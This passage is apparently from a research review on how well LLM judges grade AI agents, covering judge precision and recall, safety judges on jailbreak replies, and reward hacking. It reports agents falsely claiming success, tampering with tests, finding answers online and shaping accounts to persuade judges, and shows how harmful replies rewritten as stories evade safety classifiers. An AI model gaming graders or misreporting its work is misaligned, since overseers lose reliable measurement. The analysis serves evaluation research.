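All the judges above use models from 2024 and early 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer ones on *AgentRewardBench*, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Precision rose to between 77% and 89%, but recall was only 35% to 65%. Because recall was always lower than precision, these judges reported too low a success rate, as the rules do. The older judges overstated success on this benchmark.

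Rosset and colleagues saw the same shift when they changed only the model behind the judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut the share of failed runs that the judge passed from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successful runs that it rejected from 24% to 44%. Agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, improved modestly from 0.31 to 0.43.

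Some of this strictness may be justified. If people mistakenly labeled some failed runs as successes, a judge that notices a missing detail and correctly fails those runs will have lower measured recall. But a strict judge can also reject good work over trivial points. Rosset's team found that early versions of their own judge failed runs over details such as the difference between an apartment and a rental unit.

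Wan and colleagues gave a human expert the same test as the judges. Their benchmark, CUAStepBench, has 278 tasks on websites, desktops and phones. They chose these tasks because their own judge's verdicts on the outcomes were uncertain.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.5 working in Codex, a coding agent | 87.2% | 70.3% |
| SeekJudge-9B, a small model trained for grading | 68.6% | 80.8% |

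On these hard cases, a fifth of the runs the expert passed were failures according to the reference labels. GPT-5.5 was more precise than the expert but missed almost twice as many successes. A developer collecting training examples might prefer GPT-5.5, while someone estimating a success rate would have to account for the successes it missed.

The prompt can change a judge's strictness as much as the model can. *CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, has human labels for 272 runs on OSWorld's desktop tasks, 139 of them successful. The team tested seven open models with different prompts. The most precise combination was GLM-4.5V with a prompt that asked for redundant steps and the first error as well as a verdict, which gave 82.9% precision and 77.0% recall. A simpler prompt, which asked the same model to describe the screenshots and then decide, gave 76.8% precision and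 92.8% recall. Accuracy was similar, at 80.1% with the first prompt and 82.0% with the simpler one.

The team also sorted 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors by cause. Faulty reasoning accounted for 36% and misread screenshots for 30%. In one run, the agent had struck through all but the last few characters of a line of text, and the judge missed the omission. Misinterpreted actions and gaps in the model's knowledge of the software explained most of the rest. The evidence was missing in only one case, where the task was to compress an image to under 600 KB and no screenshot showed the file size. Better models should therefore avoid most of these errors, but a judge that receives only screenshots will always need a script to check details the screenshots don't show.

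### Judges built for grading agents

In practice, no judge can be expected to agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two AI researchers independently labelled 185 runs for control failures such as loops. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 on whether any failure had occurred and between 0.47 and 0.79 on particular kinds of failure.

Rosset and colleagues designed their judge, the Universal Verifier, around the difficulty of finding evidence in a long run. It works in several steps:

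- A language model writes a rubric from the task alone.
- The system rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each.
- It scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots. A discrepancy suggests that the agent claimed something it never saw.
- It looks for side effects, then decides separately how well the agent worked and whether the user got what they asked for.

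When a website blocks an agent, the grade for its work can differ from the grade for the outcome. An agent that finds the right product and then reaches a login wall can get full marks for its work, but the run still counts as a failure for the user.

On 140 runs labelled by the team, the verifier passed 1% of the failures and rejected 32% of the successes, and its agreement with the labels had a kappa of 0.64. The team also used these runs during development, so a set of 106 runs labelled by outside annotators is a better test. The verifier's kappa on that set was 0.58, slightly above the 0.53 to 0.57 between the annotators. The two older judges in the comparison, with their original models, had kappas of 0.13 and 0.26.

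The verifier's false-pass rate was 8% on the outside labels, though the abstract describes it as near zero. Only about 17 of the 106 runs were successes, and the published figures imply that the verifier passed about 12 of those successes and about seven of the failures. So even with a low false-pass rate, more than a third of its passes were wrong by the annotators' labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, though. After the annotators read the verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 of their verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure.

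The choice of judge can nearly double a published score. WebVoyager's own judge scored Fara-7B, a small web agent, at 74.6% success, but the Universal Verifier scored the same runs at 37.9%. The verifier rejects about three in ten real successes, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher than 37.9%, but the older judge's 74.6% is hard to defend.

Agreement is usually higher when the judge answers a narrower question. For a gpt-5 agent, Chong and colleagues report a kappa between judge and human of 0.84 on airline tasks from τ²-bench and 0.92 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks. These figures are based on only 42 and 31 grading notes, respectively, and the researchers treated the judge and human as agreeing on every note that the human found ambiguous. With other agents, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94.

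*APEX-Agents* (2026) also grades one criterion per call, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The prompt contains the task, the agent's output, a log of what the agent changed and the criterion, but not the trajectory. Compared with expert labels on individual criteria, the judge had 96.7% precision, 98.1% recall and 98.5% accuracy. A task has about four criteria, so if the errors were independent, about 6% of runs would contain at least one wrong grade.

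The best result for whole runs comes from *CUA-Universe* (2026), an environment for training and testing computer-use agents. Three annotators regraded 960 runs without knowing the judge's scores. They rated 475 of the 480 runs the judge had accepted as full successes and the other five as partial successes. They also rated 25 of the 480 runs it had rejected as full successes. After the researchers weighted the sample to match the judge's usual acceptance rate, kappa was 0.94. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a judge that checks the final state of the screen agreed with annotators on 87 of 100 runs.

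Both teams tested a judge on runs from their own pipeline, so their figures may not hold elsewhere. A kappa of 0.94 is well above the agreement between two people on the harder material in *LocalLSTC* or on Rosset's web tasks, which suggests that most of the *CUA-Universe* runs had a clear outcome.

### Biases and the remedies researchers have tried

The best-documented bias is that judges tend to accept the agent's account of events. In one *AgentRewardBench* run, the agent had to open the item in the second row and second column. It opened the second item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim as fact. In the test of different inputs, precision was less than four points lower for a judge that couldn't see the page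 at all than for one that had the final screenshot, which gives a rough idea of how much judges rely on the agent's words.

One remedy is to withhold the agent's final answer from the judge. WebJudge does this and works from selected screenshots and the action log, whereas WebVoyager's judge reads the final answer. With their original models, WebJudge passed 22% of the failed runs in Rosset's internal set and WebVoyager's judge passed 45%. When both used GPT-5.2, the rates were 7% and 10%, so most of the difference seems to have come from the models. The Universal Verifier reads the final answer but gives the screenshots priority, and it passed 1% of the failed runs. In one run, it caught an agent reporting a paper's improvement as 6.2% when the abstract on the screen gave 2.8%. The verifier differs from the other judges in several ways, so its low rate can't be attributed to this rule alone.

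Chong and colleagues use a simpler rule. If a grading note requires a tool call and the trajectory doesn't contain one, the judge must fail the note, whatever the agent wrote. The rule catches invented actions, but not calls that appear to work while leaving the database unchanged. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, points out that somebody who already knows the answer could write a trajectory with all the required evidence, and a judge that sees only the trajectory could not reliably tell it from a real one.

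Judges may also favour work by their own model. Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. The evidence from agent runs is less clear. In *AgentRewardBench*, the GPT-4o judge overstated the GPT-4o agent's success by 4.0 points, less than it overstated Claude's (5.0) or Qwen's (9.4). Chong's two lowest kappas, 0.60 and 0.71, came from tests in which gpt-4.1 was both the agent and the judge. However, those tests covered only 40 and 37 notes, and kappa doesn't show whether the errors favoured the agent.

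*APEX-Agents* ranks Gemini 3 Flash and also uses it as the judge. Its developers tried to limit any favouritism by hiding the trajectory from the judge, and found one false pass among 84 criteria when the model graded its own work. This result is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the judge still reads the output, which may have a recognisable style. Using judges from several companies is a more direct check for favouritism. *AgentVidBench* scored 600 runs with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three gave correct runs substantially higher scores than incorrect ones.

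Measurements of length and style bias come mainly from comparisons of written answers. Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy when the worse of two answers was more elaborate. Most of the 14 decision models in the study, which return a probability without writing any text, lost between 15 and 33 points. An agent's long, confident closing report could mislead a judge in the same way, but these tests don't measure that.

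Chong prompts the judge to ignore style and grammar. Splitting the decision into yes-or-no questions is more thorough, but in Subramanian's tests it improved overall accuracy mainly for weaker judges. Four of them gained 8 to 17 points on one benchmark, while the strongest gained almost nothing. A reference answer helped more when the task was to find the correct response. It raised the accuracy of Jev, one of the better decision models, from 82.3% to 91.4% on the JudgeBench benchmark. On RewardBench 2, however, a reference lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%, probably because a single reference answer can mislead a judge when several good answers exist.

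Finally, the same judge can return different verdicts on the same run. Rosset and colleagues measured kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts, and the variation came mostly from changes in the generated rubric. A gain of a few hundredths in kappa from a new prompt could therefore be chance. Developers can reduce the variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) did so for most of its judges, but the GPT-5 models' interface doesn't allow it.

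Voting is the usual alternative, and *CUARewardBench* shows that the choice of voters matters. The first row below shows a single GLM-4.5V judge with the strict prompt. The last two rows show that judge combined with a second model and with the simpler prompt.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 82.9% | 77.0% |
| Same judge twice, pass only if both runs pass | 84.3% | 65.5% |
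| Three different judges, majority | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Three different judges, verdict only if unanimous | 89.8% | 56.8% |

Asking the same judge twice raised precision by 1.4 points but lowered recall by 11.5 points. Taking a majority vote of three different judges raised overall accuracy from 80.1% to 83.1%. Requiring all three to agree produced verdicts that were right about 92% of the time, but left 94 of the 272 runs undecided. A developer collecting training examples can discard those runs, but discarding them from a benchmark would change what it measures, because they are likely to be the harder cases. Somebody would have to grade them by hand.

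### What a verdict costs

Judges take less time than people. In the 2024 study that Dong and colleagues cite, a judge agent cut evaluation time from 86 hours to 2. But the careful designs need many model calls. The Universal Verifier made 65 calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots, not counting repeated votes. *APEX-Agents* needed about 125,000 grades for 30,720 runs, and in Chong's method the number of calls is the number of grading notes times the number of votes.

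Small specialised models are the main way to make judging cheaper. Wan and colleagues describe SeekJudge-9B as hundreds of times cheaper than a large commercial model. Its F1 on *AgentRewardBench* was 9.5 points above that of the official rules, but the GPT-4o judge of 2025 was already 8.8 points above them, so the progress is more in cost than in accuracy.

Subramanian reports that grading 16 written answers to one question cost $0.083 with GPT-5.6 and extended reasoning, $0.131 with Claude Opus 5.5, and $0.005 with Jev and a reference answer. That is about 0.03 to 0.8 cents per answer. Grading a long agent run with dozens of screenshots would cost considerably more.

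A cheap judge can also pass its uncertain cases to an expensive one. On LLMBar, a benchmark of how well answers follow instructions, a cheap judge that sent 17% of the items to Opus matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, sending 60% still left accuracy about two points below Opus's. The method may save less on agent runs, which are often long, because even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points on long inputs.

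## Can automated graders tell whether a model or agent behaved safely?

In most published checks, automated safety graders agree with people on about 80% to 98% of cases. But when violations are rare, even a grader in that range can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Four established safety judges did little better than chance on replies to deliberate attacks. Graders judge agents most reliably when they check what the agent changed on the system as well as what it said.

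### Where to draw the line

People who grade safety first have to decide what counts as a violation, whereas those who grade success can usually write down the correct result in advance. Harm is also often a matter of degree. Many judges rate a reply from 1 to 5 and count a score of 3 or above as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of safety judges, a 3 means that the model gave some relevant information but left parts out or added significant caveats. Raising the cut-off to 4 would reclassify all of those replies as harmless.

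Two papers differ on whether a failed attempt at harm counts as unsafe. Suppose an agent tries to delete a colleague's files without authorisation and the system blocks it. Under the judge's instructions in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), this run is unsafe because the operation was unauthorised, although an ordinary permitted call that fails is not. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations that the agent carried out, so the same run would be safe if the agent did nothing else wrong. Both rules are defensible, but their violation rates are not comparable because the first measures what the agent is willing to do and the second measures what it does.

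Someone who reads only the last message may find a refusal even though the agent has already done part of the harm. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of explicitly malicious requests to agents, found that agents sometimes refuse after several tool calls, so its refusal check covers every message. Under the instructions in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, an unsafe action still counts as unsafe even if a later protective step limits its consequences.

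An agent that fails before it reaches the dangerous step also looks safe. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on long tasks, gives such runs a third label, "execution failed", so that runs with malformed tool calls don't count as safe.

With so many choices to make, people often disagree. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether agents had respected their limits in 160 four-turn runs, and they agreed on only 80%. The judge, GPT-5.4, matched individual annotators 78% of the time, so it disagreed with people about as often as they disagreed with each other. When both annotators agreed, it matched their label in 85% of those runs. The two annotators for *LPS-Bench* agreed on 210 of 216 runs (97%). Having a written safety criterion for each case probably explains part of the difference, but working on the same team may also have made them more likely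 to agree.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company screens 10,000 agent runs, and 1% of them contain a violation. Its grader catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable runs. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 runs with violations, but also 495 of the 9,900 acceptable runs. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct.

This grader gives the right verdict on 95% of all runs. A grader that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of them but would catch no violations, so overall agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare. The next table shows how the same grader performs at different base rates.

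| True share of violations | Share of runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 95% |
| 20% | 23.0% | 83% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

A validation set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases shows only the result in the first row. When a developer then uses the grader on ordinary traffic, the result may match one of the last two rows instead.

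The consequences depend on how the flags are used. If people review them, the grader has cut their reading from 10,000 runs to 590 and missed only five violations, which may be worthwhile. If someone publishes the flagged share as the violation rate, they report 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. Real improvements also become hard to see, because a drop in the true rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the flagged share only from 5.9% to 5.1%.

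In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human annotator checked a Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge's safety verdicts on 855 replies from agents with long-term memory. The judge missed only 2 of the 177 replies that the annotator considered unsafe, but it wrongly flagged 112 others, so 61% of its flags were correct. The two agreed on about 87% of replies. On the narrower question of whether memory had caused a violation, the judge caught all 81 cases that the annotator found but wrongly flagged another 80. Agreement rose to about 91%, while the share of correct flags fell to 50%.

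About a fifth of the replies in the first test were unsafe, probably far more than in ordinary use. If 1% were unsafe and the judge made errors at the same rates, only about 6% of the replies it flagged would be unsafe.

### Judges on replies to attacks

Safety is also harder to judge in attack studies, because an attack can change the form of the replies as well as their content. Developers usually validate a safety judge on a fixed set of examples, and its accuracy there may not carry over to distorted text from a different model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests whether that accuracy carries over.

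The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of 400, and sent them to four open models, from the small Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B. They used five methods, ranging from asking directly to automated attacks. A version of the StrongREJECT judge scored every reply. People labelled only the replies that the judge scored above 0.5 for harm, because most attempts fail and labelling a large sample of refusals would have used up the budget.

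This produced 6,642 human labels on the five-point scale. The researchers supplied 2,370 of them, and outside labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz supplied the rest. In a manual review of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a reply was harmful.

They then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier. For each model and attack pair, they drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, 2,746 in all, so that guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for Gemma-27B.

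A different cut-off would not have helped much. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and 0.5 is chance. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes, and on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

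To estimate the effect on published results, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge flags an attack as successful on 80% of requests but only half of those flags are correct, the scaled rate is 40%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after scaling. That attack makes by far the most attempts per request, so it has the most chances to produce a false alarm.

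The most important limitation of the labels is that people labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged. The study therefore can't show how many harmful replies that judge missed. Scaling the number of flagged replies by the judge's precision corrects for false alarms but not for these misses.

The labels also record whether the model tried to comply, not whether its answer would have been useful. Malicious code that doesn't run still counts as harmful. A judge that looks for useful content will disagree with some of these labels even when it applies its own standard correctly. This could explain some of the apparent misses, but not the false alarms, since a reply that doesn't try to comply is harmless by either standard.

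The third problem is an error in the paper. It reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are probably right, because the paper also states that the number of replies falls as the harm score rises from 1 to 5. In that case, only 22% of the replies flagged by the StrongREJECT judge were harmful. If 78% were harmful, the case against that judge would be much weaker.

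The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies to a request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags were correct and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one flag was right would rise from 22% with one flagged reply to 71% with five. The real gain is probably smaller, because some requests consistently mislead the judges.

### Why the same classifier scored 88% elsewhere

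*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reached a much more favourable result. It compared six evaluators from the jailbreak literature on two sets of human-labelled replies. JailbreakQR has 400 replies from four models, each labelled by three annotators. JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals, of which 73 are successful jailbreaks. On JailbreakQR, an evaluator called JADES did best, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of replies and wrongly flagging 5.8% of the failed attacks. StrongREJECT's rubric came second with 89.5% agreement, and the HarmBench classifier reached 88.3%.

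For three of the evaluators, the published percentages imply the following counts on JailMeter-Eva.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed jailbreaks | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 | 6 | 3.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 65 | 15 | 8 | 5.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 55 | 30 | 18 | 11.7% |

JailbreakBench's 85.5% accuracy on this set is only a modest improvement over the 78% an evaluator would get by calling every attack a failure. More than a third of the attacks it marked as successful had actually failed. The overall attack success rate it measured was still close to the rate from human labels (26% against 22%), because missed jailbreaks offset many of the false alarms.

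Mu's results and those of *A Coin Flip for Safety* can both be right, because the two studies used very different samples. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 replies, and is right on all 800 plain refusals but only 55% of the 200 hard cases. Its overall accuracy is 91%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes close to measuring only the hard cases, because its first judge had already removed the replies that looked harmless.

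This can't be the whole explanation, since JailMeter-Eva also leaves out refusals and the evaluators still did well on it. The filter in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also selected replies that had misled one judge, and such replies tend to mislead other judges too. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that the other three judges all got wrong. The studies also differ in the models that wrote the replies, the attacks and the definition of harm.

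Mu's figures are therefore the better guide to how often an evaluator will be right on a broad mix of replies, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* better shows how far to trust its flags when an attack has produced thousands of replies. The latter paper's sample is too selective to support its broader claim that safety judges are little better than a coin flip. It also tested only specialised judges from 2024, and larger general models have done better on less selective samples. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human safety verdict on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%), although the researchers had re-examined the disagreements, which may have raised the figure. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o agreed on 86.0% of 400 outputs (kappa 0.738) with one annotator who worked without seeing its verdicts.

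Five of Mu's six evaluators use a general language model, and he gave all five the same one, so their differences come from how they divide up the question. JailbreakBench gives a single overall verdict. StrongREJECT scores refusal, specificity and convincingness separately. JADES breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences that address each one, and scores each answer separately. A reply that sounds helpful but leaves out the essential information can easily be judged a successful jailbreak in a single overall verdict, but it would score near zero on most of its sub-questions.

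However, splitting the question isn't enough if the parts are badly chosen. JailbreakRadar also uses three criteria, but one can be met by merely expressing willingness, and JailbreakRadar did noticeably worse than JADES and StrongREJECT. Evaluators may also have an advantage on test sets built by their own developers. JADES and JailbreakQR share developers, as do JailMeter, a sixth evaluator, and JailMeter-Eva. This probably doesn't explain the ranking, because JADES came first on both sets and JailMeter did not reach the top three even on its own set.

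### The same harm in a different style

False alarms inflate an attack's success rate, but a judge can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 replies, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. The rewrites were meant to preserve the meaning, and human annotators' labels for them matched the original labels at least 99% of the time.

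The judges were less consistent. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each one missed.

| Judge | Original replies | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

LLaMA Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful replies in story form, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 18%. The bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate. There were only 50 harmful replies, so each one counts for two percentage points and the smaller changes could be chance. The HarmBench classifier's increase of 12 misses is less likely to be chance.

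These rewrites were not designed to deceive a judge. When Eiras and colleagues altered replies to do that, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies, failed to flag any of the harmful ones. A low attack success rate may therefore result from the judge missing harmful replies rather than from the model resisting attacks. Models also differ in the style of their replies, so a judge that is sensitive to style can distort a comparison between them.

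### What the agent said and what it did

With a chatbot, the possible harm is the text itself. An agent can also act, and code can check many of its actions directly. Andriushchenko and colleagues built most of the AgentHarm grader from hand-written conditions and left only narrow questions to an LLM judge. One of the 110 basic tasks is to order a forged passport. Code checks whether the agent called the right simulated tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and the LLM judges only whether the email requests the passport. The LLM is needed because an agent can call the right tools without doing the harm. For example, GPT-4o sometimes sent a respectful message when the task was to send an abusive one.

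An agent gets partial credit for meeting some of a task's conditions, so one that does half of every malicious task gets the same 50% harm score as one that completes half of the tasks and refuses the rest. The benchmark therefore reports a refusal rate alongside the harm score. It also includes a harmless version of each task, which helps show whether a low harm score comes from caution or inability.

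Andriushchenko and colleagues inspected many samples by hand, but they don't report in their main text how often the grader agreed with human labels. They acknowledge that the grader can miss a valid alternative way to do a task, which would make an agent look safer than it is.

Simulated tools can't show what would have happened on a real machine. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called OpenClaw on a working Linux system with 117 basic harmful instructions, such as disabling a system's activity log. One LLM judge reads only the instruction and the agent's final message, and decides whether the agent claimed to have finished. A second judge compares snapshots of the system from before and after the run, and this evidence overrides anything the agent said. The software then restores the system so one run can't affect the next.

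Six students labelled 351 of these runs, two per run, and the researchers settled the disagreements. The judge of the agent's words differed from the final human labels on 4.0% of runs (a kappa of 0.918), and the judge of the system's state differed on 2.0% (0.960). Agreement was very high for both, but the students and the second judge worked from the same snapshots. The 0.960 shows that the judge reads the snapshots correctly, but the snapshots could still miss some damage. The check also covered only the basic instructions, without the attacks that the benchmark adds in its other tests.

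With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, the agent's runs divided as follows.

| | System changed as instructed | System unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent claimed to have finished** | 37.5% | 4.9% |
| **Agent made no such claim** | 3.2% | 54.5% |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a grader that read only the messages would have put the rate of harmful runs at 42.4%, slightly above the 40.6% that the system's state shows. These totals don't support their conclusion that such grading makes agents look safer than they are. For all six models they tested on OpenClaw, false claims of success were at least as common as harmful changes that the agent didn't report.

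Individual runs give a stronger reason to check the system. A grader that read only the messages would have called the 3.2% of runs in the lower left cell safe, but they were harmful and made up about 8% of all harmful runs. In one of these runs, for example, an agent might decline to send a confidential file after it has already sent it. Not every run in that cell contains a refusal, though, because the labelling rules put a plan or an unclear answer in the same category as a refusal.

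Grader error may also explain some of the mismatch between words and actions, which ranged from 8% to 10% of runs across the six models. Zhang and colleagues argue that the 2.0% error rate of the judge of the system's state is far too low to explain the mismatch. However, errors by the other judge can also create false mismatches, and the two error rates add up to 6.0%. Some of the mismatch is therefore probably real, but the true rate could be much lower than reported.

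### When the evidence is mixed or missing

*SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents follow the rules in skill files, which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of work. One rule requires the agent to delete clinical notes after processing them, and an agent that reports success but leaves the notes on the disk has broken it. The grader is a program that examines files, commands and written output. It checks first for evidence of a violation, then for evidence that the agent followed the rule. If it finds too little of either, it returns "inconclusive".

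The order of these steps strongly affects the unsafe rate. In a test of 16 runs, six had evidence of both violation and compliance. The unsafe rate was 37.5% when evidence of a violation took precedence, 18.8% when evidence of compliance did, and zero when mixed runs counted as inconclusive. Chen and colleagues defend the first rule because the evidence of violations came mostly from actions, such as running a forbidden command, while the evidence of compliance often came from text, such as mentioning the right requirement.

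That is a good reason to put violations first, although 16 runs are too few to estimate how often the choice matters. "Unsafe" is also a broad label in this benchmark. One of the six mixed runs counted as a violation because the agent left a schedule number out of a handoff note, which is much less serious than leaving medical records on a disk.

Inconclusive runs can also distort a comparison. On the benchmark, Codex with GPT-5.5 had an unsafe rate of 70.2%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had 35.1%. But the grader confirmed that each was safe in 29.8% of runs. It reached no verdict on the other 35.1% of the Opus runs, so the true unsafe rate for Opus could be anywhere from 35.1% to 70.2%. Leaving out the unresolved runs would give 54%. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* leaves out unresolved runs in which it found no violation, but it also reports how many runs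 received a verdict, which readers need in order to interpret the rate.

Another option is to send only the unclear runs to an LLM judge. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests phone agents with apps that contain hostile instructions. A program checks the final state first, and an LLM judge reads the runs that the program can't settle. A human expert relabelled 76 of those runs and agreed with the judge on 70 (92.1%). Most disagreements were about whether the agent had read the hostile text before it stopped, which matters because an agent that never saw the text hasn't shown that it would resist it. The expert and the judge did not differ systematically on whether an agent that had seen the text then began a risky action.

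LLM judges seem to do best when a safety question concerns one identifiable event. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of three LLM judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on whether an agent had respected limits on reading files, left its environment intact and avoided exhausting the machine's resources. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout, which required tracking every action in a long log and working out the combined result.

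## What happens when an agent works for the score instead of the task?

Most of the error rates so far come from agents that were trying to do the task. They no longer hold when an agent looks for anything that will pass, because it then seeks out runs that the grader wrongly passes. This is grader gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking or cheating. An audit of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks found it in 37% of passes. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than most others on ordinary tasks, but this may not be true on tasks with no honest solution.

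### Why measured error rates stop applying

A false pass rate is an average over the wrong runs in some sample. Suppose reviewers find that a grader passes every correct run and 2% of the wrong ones. An agent that can solve 30% of the tasks scores 31.4% if it submits once. If it instead makes varied attempts at each task and stops when one passes, and the grader's errors are independent between attempts, its score rises as follows.

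| Attempts per task | Unsolved tasks that pass anyway | Score | Share of passes deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 31.4% | 96% |
| 10 | 18% | 42.8% | 70% |
| 50 | 64% | 74.5% | 40% |

The grader is equally good in all three rows. False passes become more common because the agent keeps the attempt that passed and drops the others, including those the grader correctly rejected. In practice the grader's errors are not independent, and a test suite that rejects one wrong patch will often reject the next for the same reason, so false passes may increase more slowly than the rows show. They can also increase much faster, because an agent that finds the gap in the grader needs only one attempt. A flaw that honest agents hit once in a thousand runs may then produce a false pass almost every time.

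Training can have the same effect even when the agent doesn't plan it, because rewarding a faulty run makes similar runs more likely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The models exploited them at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained heavily by reward. The related model DeepSeek-V3 did so substantially less. That is only one pair of models, but the difference is what one would expect if training by reward encourages shortcuts.

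*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built in April 2026 to exploit graders. The agent got near-perfect scores on most of eight well-known benchmarks without solving a single task. This shows that the benchmarks can be exploited, but not that the models on their leaderboards exploited them. The Berkeley agent scored 73% on OSWorld, whereas the two ordinary agents that Cui and colleagues tested on a repaired edition got no false passes.

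### Three kinds of shortcut

The simplest shortcut is to find the answer somewhere else. The grader is right to pass the submitted string or patch, but task validity fails because the pass no longer shows that the agent has the ability being tested. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites two measurements. Datacurve, which makes the DeepSWE benchmark, flagged 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-Bench Pro because the agent had used the project's version history. Han and colleagues found that agents with a search tool located the correct labels online for about 3% of benchmark questions.

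An agent can also alter the tests, the scoring code or the files they depend on. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark of machine-learning tasks that records such tampering separately from access to held-out answers. It tracks every change to the code and logs which files the agent opens. The rate of gaming seems to depend heavily on the task. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks in 2025, but in over 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on some of those research tasks, where the agent could see the scoring function.

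An agent can persuade an LLM judge without access to the grader, because the judge has to read what the agent produces. In the best-known demonstration, which involved written answers, Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that ignores the question and always returns the same text. It scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares answers. There is no reason to expect the same figure for agent runs, but judges tend to accept an agent's account of events, so an agent that shapes its account for the judge starts with an advantage.

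### Twenty-two models on 23 cybersecurity tasks

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how often ordinary agents take such shortcuts. They used 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, in which the agent has to recover a secret string by exploiting a weakness in a practice system or a cipher. The string check is sound, but every agent in the study could search the web, and people have published solutions to tasks like these, which come from public competitions held between 2022 and 2024.

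Each of the 22 models, from seven companies, attempted every task once under each of three conditions. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard instruction told the agent to solve the task legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the answer from its surroundings. The severe instruction listed the forbidden actions, said the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

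The researchers audited all 1,518 runs, then left out 23 runs by Grok 4.20 under the standard instruction because the model had mostly quit without doing anything.

| | Baseline | Standard instruction | Severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
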